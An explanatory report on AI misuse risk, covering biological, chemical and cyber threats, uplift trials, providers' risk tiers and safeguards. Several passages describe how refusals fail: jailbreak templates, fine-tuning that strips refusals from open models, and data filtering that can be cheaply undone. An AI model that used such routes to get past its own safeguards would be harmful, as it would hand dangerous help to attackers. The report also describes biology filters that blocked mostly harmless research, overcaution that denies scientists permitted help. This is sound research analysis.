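In refusal training, the most familiar method, a developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes the model's answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, may still extract it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request on one version of a jailbreak test, but no model had a perfect average score across three published attack templates.

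Refusals also depend on the wording of a request, which is weak evidence of the person's intentions. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about a virus, so a model that answers the researcher may also help the attacker. Stricter training blocks more attackers from getting answers, but it also blocks more researchers.

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can remove its refusals with fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. A few hundred training steps are often enough. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that developers of open models also have fewer other safeguards, such as monitoring.

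Vetted access limits who can use a capability without removing it. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Participants included large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

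Vetted access preserves nearly all the benefit for the people on the list, but others have to wait, including small firms and public bodies that may need help most. The advantage is also temporary. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks. Vetting can give defenders those months to prepare before open models catch up.

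### Removing hazardous training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning hazardous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

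The strictest version removed every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final training stage and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on the WMDP biology questions. When the models had to evaluate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers also tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

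Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied to it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a research abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered them well. A model with a search tool may therefore find what its developer removed. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes chosen topics, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

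O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated skills in their experiment, but some of the removed knowledge was itself useful. The WMDP questions cover viral vectors, for example, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Removing knowledge of them makes a model safer in one respect but less useful to a medical researcher.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so that the rest of a mostly harmless document could stay. Their models were too small to test for dangerous skills, so they removed medical content as a substitute. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but its results in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably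 change.

Rathi and Radford also measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. It would need about 1/7,000 of what they had used on the filtered model, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as models grew.

Later work has raised doubts about how long the effect lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good with others. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations,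 but 99% of the improvement for other proteins.

That is a good separation, but restoring the lost performance in the largest model took at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. The data may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and contain only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

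*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model to predict the unwanted material badly. In a model with about a billion parameters, suppression raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the safeguard from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. That is about 21 times as much, but only 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

These studies weaken the claim that developers cannot separate harmful uses from useful ones, at least for specialised facts. They provide much less evidence about general skills such as programming. No set of documents teaches only malicious programming, and a model that could not understand how programs fail would be bad at writing them. The models studied are also all far smaller than the leading ones, which may be better at inferring missing facts from the information that remains.

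For models that stay on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the hazardous knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. A gene therapy laboratory would then get full answers while an anonymous user would not. This would not work for a downloadable model, whose users can supply their own documents.

Filtering is also dual-use. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods and censorship, points out that a government could use the same tools to remove historical events or political views from a model. Users may find such gaps hard to notice, because a model that has never learned about an event does not have to refuse questions about it.

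### What a model adds to existing risk

Wide access makes it likely that a few users will have bad intentions. If one person in 100,000 would misuse a model, a million users include ten such people. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

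AI agents also make more mistakes in total as people use them more. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes important data once in every million tasks. If users give it five million tasks a day, it will make this mistake about five times a day. Vetting the users would not prevent these mistakes, because the users did nothing wrong.

But access to a dangerous skill through a model doesn't always add much danger, because people may already be able to get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or another model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond these alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. The table applies these steps to an invented example, a model that might help criminals lock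 a hospital's files and demand a ransom.

| Step | Question in the example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Which criminals would use the model, and for which part of the attack? |
| Analyse the existing risk | How often do such attacks succeed without it? |
| Analyse existing defences | Do hospitals keep backups and install security updates quickly? |
| Find evidence of marginal risk | How much more often do people succeed with the model than with older tools? |
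| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Can hospitals use the same model to repair their software in time? |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Do the test participants have the skill and patience of real criminals? |

Marginal risk differs from uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. A model could double a beginner's success in a laboratory exercise and still add little risk if real attackers would fail at a later stage. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their conclusion does not show that the risk was small.

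Developers now use the idea in their own assessments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with models anyone can already download. On 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, Beam scored 62.4%, while three open models scored between 77% and 78.2%. For biological weapons, the developer used knowledge tests, agent tasks, refusals and a study with human participants. It found Beam's added contribution "immaterial" and classified the risk as limited.

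Comparing a new model with those already available is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose a new open model appears every six months and each one raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. After five years, the chance would have risen by ten points. Regulators would notice this only if they also compared new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024.

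Publishing a model permanently changes the baseline. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its parameters are public.

### Whether defences keep up

Better models raise systemic risk only if attackers gain more from them than defenders do. This comparison is called the offence-defence balance. The idea comes from military studies, where it compares how much each side must invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether one balance can cover everything the term is used for, such as the number of attacks, the damage and the cost of protection. For example, a new tool might make attacks more frequent but less damaging.

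Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, growing investment first helps attackers and later helps defenders. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same probability, p, of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so on average they have:

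usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If software has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them, attackers can use about 9, the ones they found and defenders missed. At 50% they can use about 25, but at 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. Improving both sides' tools therefore increases the danger at first and reduces it later, once defenders find almost every flaw.

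The calculation assumes that defenders use the tools and repair what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that many organisations may not invest in this. If attackers find 90% of the flaws while a hospital still finds only 10%, attackers have 81 unrepaired flaws to choose from.

The result also does not apply to every technology. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe's review of military examples found that technologies differ widely and that missiles probably favour the attacker. Biology may be similar, since even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

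Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend addressing catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, by improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples in their 2026 essay include stricter screening of orders for synthetic biology products and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

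They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep the capability out of the wrong hands. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no equivalent material, its basic methods are public, and rivals catch up with the leading companies within months. A regime that relied on restricting access could fail after one breakthrough that made training much cheaper. Ho and colleagues' estimates of rapid gains in training efficiency considerably strengthen this objection.

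In an essay that discusses Kapoor and Narayanan's work, Thompson agrees with much of what they say about jobs but is more worried about misuse. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop abilities its developers did not expect, and that governments may therefore need unusual powers to stop a release. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports his point about unexpected abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such powers would have to keep expanding, from licensing models to restricting open release and perhaps research.

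They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, but they acknowledge that attackers can move faster. The slow adoption that protects jobs could therefore also delay defence in places such as schools and hospitals. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up society's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay is less optimistic. It calls government action on resilience underwhelming and does not predict a smooth transition by default.

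Resilience and restricted access can support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A delay of a few months is valuable when a repair takes weeks, but achieves much less when a defence takes years to build, as a new vaccine factory might.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company offers a model to 1,000,000 people, each of whom gains €500 from it, for a total benefit of €500 million. Ten of these people would misuse it, and the model raises each one's chance of causing €10 billion of damage by 0.4 percentage points. The expected damage is 10 × 0.004 × €10 billion, or €400 million, which leaves a net gain of €100 million.

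The company could vet its users instead. Suppose vetting stops nine of the ten but also reduces the benefit by 5%, because some honest users give up or have to wait.

| | Open to all | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | €500 million | €475 million |
| Expected damage | €400 million | €40 million |
| Net gain | €100 million | €435 million |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 3.9% | 0.4% |

Vetting costs €25 million and avoids €360 million of expected damage. It also makes the decision less sensitive to error. With open access, the net gain disappears if the model raises each person's chance of causing the damage by 0.5 points instead of 0.4, a difference too small for any experiment to measure. With vetting, the gain disappears only if the increase reaches 4.75 points.

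A developer that counts only the risk its model adds to that of existing models should count only the added benefit too. If a free model already offers most of the same help and accounts for three quarters of the increase in danger, the company's new model adds only €100 million of expected damage. But the free model may also provide three quarters of the benefit, in which case the new one adds only €125 million of value and the net gain falls to €25 million.

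The €100 million gain from open access is an average of very different outcomes. In about 96 cases out of 100, society gains €500 million, and in the other four it loses at least €9.5 billion. If the same situation recurred every year, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 years would be about 63% with open access, compared with about 10% with vetting. A company could have a long run of good years and wrongly conclude that vetting was unnecessary.

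Rare extreme losses can turn a net gain into a net loss. Suppose that one disaster in a hundred causes €1 trillion of damage instead of €10 billion. The expected damage with open access nearly doubles to €796 million, and the net gain of €100 million becomes a loss of €296 million. The whole change comes from an event with a chance of about one in 2,500, for which there may be no historical data.

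The sum also treats every decision as reversible. Suppose the true increase in danger is either zero or 0.8 points, with equal probability, and a year of vetted use would reveal which. A company that publishes its model immediately cannot later restrict access, and the expected net gain is €100 million a year. If the company waits, it can publish the model if the increase proves to be zero and otherwise continue vetted use, for an expected net gain of €447.5 million a year after the trial. Some losses, such as deaths, are permanent under either policy, whatever the later benefit to users.

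Finally, a net total does not show who gains and who loses. The benefit in the example goes to a million users and the company that charges them, while the damage may fall on people who have never used the model. If all the damage fell on a city of 500,000, residents would lose an average of €20,000 each.

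## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The Code of Practice's specified risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers both attacks and accidents. Samwald and colleagues write that a model could add to this risk by significantly lowering the barriers to entry, so that more people can attempt an attack, or by significantly increasing "the potential impact achieved", so that people who could already attack can do more harm. Both apply at every stage, from designing a weapon to using it.

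Testing whether a model lowers barriers requires a different method from testing whether it increases the potential impact. To test for lower barriers, researchers can give the model to beginners and see whether they succeed at work that normally takes training. Beginners rarely get far enough to reveal much about the potential impact, so researchers need to measure how much further the model takes experts who can already do much of the work. A model could also cause an accident without any malicious actor, by giving a legitimate laboratory a wrong safety instruction.

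### Why most of the debate concerns biology

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and governments guard the existing stocks. A model can explain the physics, much of which has been in textbooks for decades, but it cannot supply the material. It might help a state that has the necessary facilities run them a little better, but such a state would also have its own scientists.

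Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. As with nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting the material. Radiological material is easier to find, because hospitals and factories use it, but governments license and track the more dangerous sources.

Governments control many of the ingredients of chemical weapons, and a chemical cannot reproduce, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and spread. But AI can help with the search for new substances. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts how researchers ran a drug-discovery system in reverse and got 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That was a specialised system, and somebody would still have had to make the molecules. The article also reports that many scientists consider the existing protections sufficient.

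An infectious agent, by contrast, can multiply and spread from person to person, so a small group could cause enormous harm. Medical laboratories also routinely use much of the equipment and material an attacker would need, so governments cannot restrict them as they restrict uranium. Lack of skill is therefore a larger part of the barrier to an attack, and a model might supply some of that skill. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cover only chemical and biological weapons, and most of the tests for those thresholds concern biology.

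### The same skills in medicine

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body and changing what it does. Designing a new protein that attaches to a chosen target used to require specialised biology models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do this through reasoning and code, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets.

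About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a news report in *Nature*. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, compared with 18% if the rate were 1%. But binding is an early step, and most candidates that bind never become medicines.

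Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is much further along. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Insilico found the drug with its own specialised software, so the trial is evidence for AI in medicine generally but only indirect evidence for general-purpose models.

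General-purpose models can also improve routine laboratory work. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to optimise a method for molecular cloning, the assembly and copying of pieces of DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes over several rounds of experiments and introduced a new mechanism. Laboratories use cloning to study diseases and produce medicines such as insulin, but it is also one of the skills that worry biosecurity researchers.

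In an exercise that Anthropic ran with the consultancy Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a fictional engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. If models can make up for missing specialists when people plan a defence, they might do the same for people planning an attack.

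### Measuring uplift with questions

Asking a model questions is the least expensive way to test it for dangerous biological skill. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers problems that come up in practical laboratory work. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and many of its questions include images. A question typically offers between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works.

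Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties. Models from 2026 score well above the experts' average. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

These scores measure models working alone, whereas an attacker would be a person using one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between using several models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models.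 Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Novice participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert results were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which means that the novices did not make full use of that help. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use, despite the models' safeguards.

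The gap is too large for chance to explain easily, but the comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and ten novices are a small sample for the written tasks. Participants also did all the work at a computer, so nobody had to keep cells alive.

### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the providers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

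The participants had to complete five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

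The other results were somewhat better for the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

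Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The estimate is uncertain mainly because so few people finished. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

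The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn untrained people into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Physical skill is part of the explanation. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to put into writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A list of questions does not test this, and a chatbot's text does not convey it well. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to do something.

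Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners lack the knowledge to ask good questions or notice a wrong answer. The VCT uses precise questions written by experts, whereas a beginner may describe a problem so poorly that even a capable model misunderstands it. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

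Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. With other researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the cloning task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

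This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. The success rate was 21% overall (12 of 56), but 41% among those who chose correctly (12 of 29). If everyone had chosen correctly, the rate could still have been lower than 41%, because those who did may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, some failures that looked like poor manual skill began with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

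Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the trial. Some see it as confirmation that hands-on experience is a barrier that better text cannot remove. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues argue that security experts should not rely on inexperience to stop an attack.

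The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which many experts had expected to be difficult. However, only about one person in 17 across both groups completed all three core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a newer model.

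Greater success in a laboratory also doesn't raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a survey of subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. Respondents thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement, and the group had been too confident about the trial itself, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks.

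As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using 2026 models. Regulators would learn more from such a trial than from another question set on which models already beat most experts. It would have to include people with some training, because they are more likely than complete beginners to recognise a bad answer and finish the work.

### Models that providers have moved to a higher tier

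Several of the largest providers have acted without waiting for that evidence. They set capability levels in advance, called risk tiers, at which they must have stronger safeguards. Since 2025, they have treated a number of models as having reached one of these tiers for biological or chemical weapons.

| Date | Model | Decision | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 | Uplift trials, and a risk the company could not rule out |
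| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as "High" capability | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Early-warning threshold reached | Technical knowledge shown in tests |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 | Company's overall assessment |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 | Company's overall assessment |
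| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 | Automated tests and expert reviews |

Zhang and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 notably improved beginners' ability to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to act as if it could. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way a month later. Google sets its early-warning threshold below its actual danger level to give itself time to prepare.

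Anthropic's current tiers are CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team developing a new kind of weapon could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need. CB-1 roughly matches the Code's concern about lower barriers and CB-2 its concern about greater impact, although replacing a rare specialist also removes a barrier.

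For CB-1, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests of Mythos 5.1. Besides the VCT, these included two long virology planning tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The company also tested whether the model could get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success and plans to stop using it. The company says it is not fully confident whether the model has crossed the CB-1 threshold and treats the model as if it has.

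The decision on CB-2 depended much more on human judgement. Experts in biology, chemistry and defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists gave it a median of 2, the level for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0. The chemists were too few and too divided to establish how useful the model is to a chemist, so the biological evidence is stronger.

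The reviewers also found errors that would be serious in a weapons project. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten, some figures were guesses, and the model kept returning to the same design. Users who knew enough to challenge the model often caught these mistakes, while others built on them. Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2025 conversations, although the newer model was working on much harder problems.

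A model may fall only slightly short of CB-2. When Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic judged that the less capable Opus 5 did not reach CB-2 either. A model without a CB-2 label may therefore still be dangerous in expert hands, and preventing harm depends heavily on its safeguards.

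Other developers have reached different results with other tests. Beam's developer, for example, classified the model's biological risk as limited after comparing it with models anyone can download. Each company also defines its own tiers, so one provider might place a model in a higher tier than another would.

### What the safeguards cost biologists

Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block risky biology questions, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, blocked questions went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of biology questions rerouted this way as "sometimes comically" broad.

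Even a fairly accurate filter can block mostly harmless conversations. Suppose users have a million conversations about biology, 100 of which are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the conversations it blocks will be harmless. If the developer cuts wrongful blocks by 85% without missing more dangerous conversations, the filter will block about 3,000 harmless ones.

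In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most biologists gained from the change, but a vaccine researcher may need help that is still blocked. The size of the cut suggests that the original filters had stopped a great deal of ordinary science, but it does not show how many dangerous requests the looser filters now let through.

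Biomedical researchers whose work remains blocked can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme, which Anthropic had recently expanded, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As with other vetted access, the programme may exclude some honest users, such as a student or a small laboratory without an established record.

Vetting scientists does not remove the risk either. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that it feared could support biological weapons, and it blocked the conversations. In *Anthropic report*, an account of the cases, the physician Gounder (2026) points out that the company blocked them voluntarily and that American law contained no comparable protection. A degree or a university address shows that someone can do the work but gives little indication of its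 purpose. A verification programme therefore also needs to review the project and monitor how people use the model after they get access.

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) mentions the drawbacks for researchers in one of its recitals. It encourages targeted methods that, for example, reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical effort. Two such methods are filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data and limiting access to vetted users.

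The recital sets no limit on how much benefit a provider may sacrifice, and "unduly" is hard to apply without figures. A provider could measure the loss by testing its filters on a large set of real questions from vaccine, cancer and toxicology laboratories, then publishing the share they block and the share of dangerous test requests they miss. The AI Office could then compare providers on both measures. At present, a company that blocks too little risks a catastrophe and a fine, while blocking too much mostly harms researchers, who have to find another tool or do without.

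## Large-scale cyberattacks

The Code of Practice defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Samwald and colleagues include in this risk both lower barriers for new attackers and greater impact from existing attackers, as they do for weapons. In their examples, a model finds security flaws automatically, writes programs to exploit them, helps during an attack or lets attackers reach many more targets.

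The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" set a high threshold, which a chatbot that helps one criminal write a convincing scam email does not meet. It is less clear whether thousands of simple break-ins would count as sophisticated, and most of the AI-assisted attacks that officials have described so far are of that kind.

### How attackers and repairers use the same skill

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things its developers did not intend. Suppose a mail server reserves space for a sender's name but never checks how long the name is. A very long name can then overwrite other parts of memory and crash the program or give the sender control of it. To find the mistake, a person or a model has to read the code, work out what unexpected input would do and test the idea. Attackers and defenders both do this work. The attacker then builds a working attack,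 while the defender adds a length check, checks that the fix breaks nothing else and sends users the corrected version, called a patch.

Who benefits depends partly on who finds a flaw first. Developers have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees the program. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it until somebody notices.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Suppose 100,000 organisations run the mail server, and every ten days half of those still unprotected install the patch. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, 12,500 organisations are still exposed when it is ready. If a model cuts the 30 days to one, about 93,300 are exposed. Installing patches twice as fast would only lower that number to about 87,100. To get back to 12,500, half of the organisations still unprotected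 would have to install the patch every eight hours, which is 30 times the original rate.

Many organisations cannot do that. A hospital has to check that an update does not stop its scanners from working, and a power company may be able to restart a control system only during planned maintenance.

Lower costs could also make more attacks profitable. A criminal who gets a €50,000 ransom from one victim in 100 earns an average of €500 per attempt, so an attempt that costs €1,000 isn't worth making. If a model cuts the cost to €20, the criminal can make money even from small firms that would pay only €5,000. Defenders save money too, because a developer repairs a flaw once for all users while attackers pay for each target. But users benefit only after they install the patch.

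The European Commission judged in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI was improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them, and called this "a structural imbalance to the advantage of the attackers".

### What models could do in 2026

Anthropic gave only selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after the model showed strong results in finding and exploiting software flaws. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Tests by outsiders are more valuable because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and so had reasons to present their models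 as powerful and themselves as careful.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found that the most advanced models can complete increasingly long cybersecurity tasks without human help. According to the European Commission's summary of the results, the length of these tasks has been doubling over months rather than years, and the pace may be increasing. If it doubled every six months, models would go from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in two years. However, the institute ran its tests in controlled conditions, whereas a real company may have staff who notice an intrusion and shut the attacker out.

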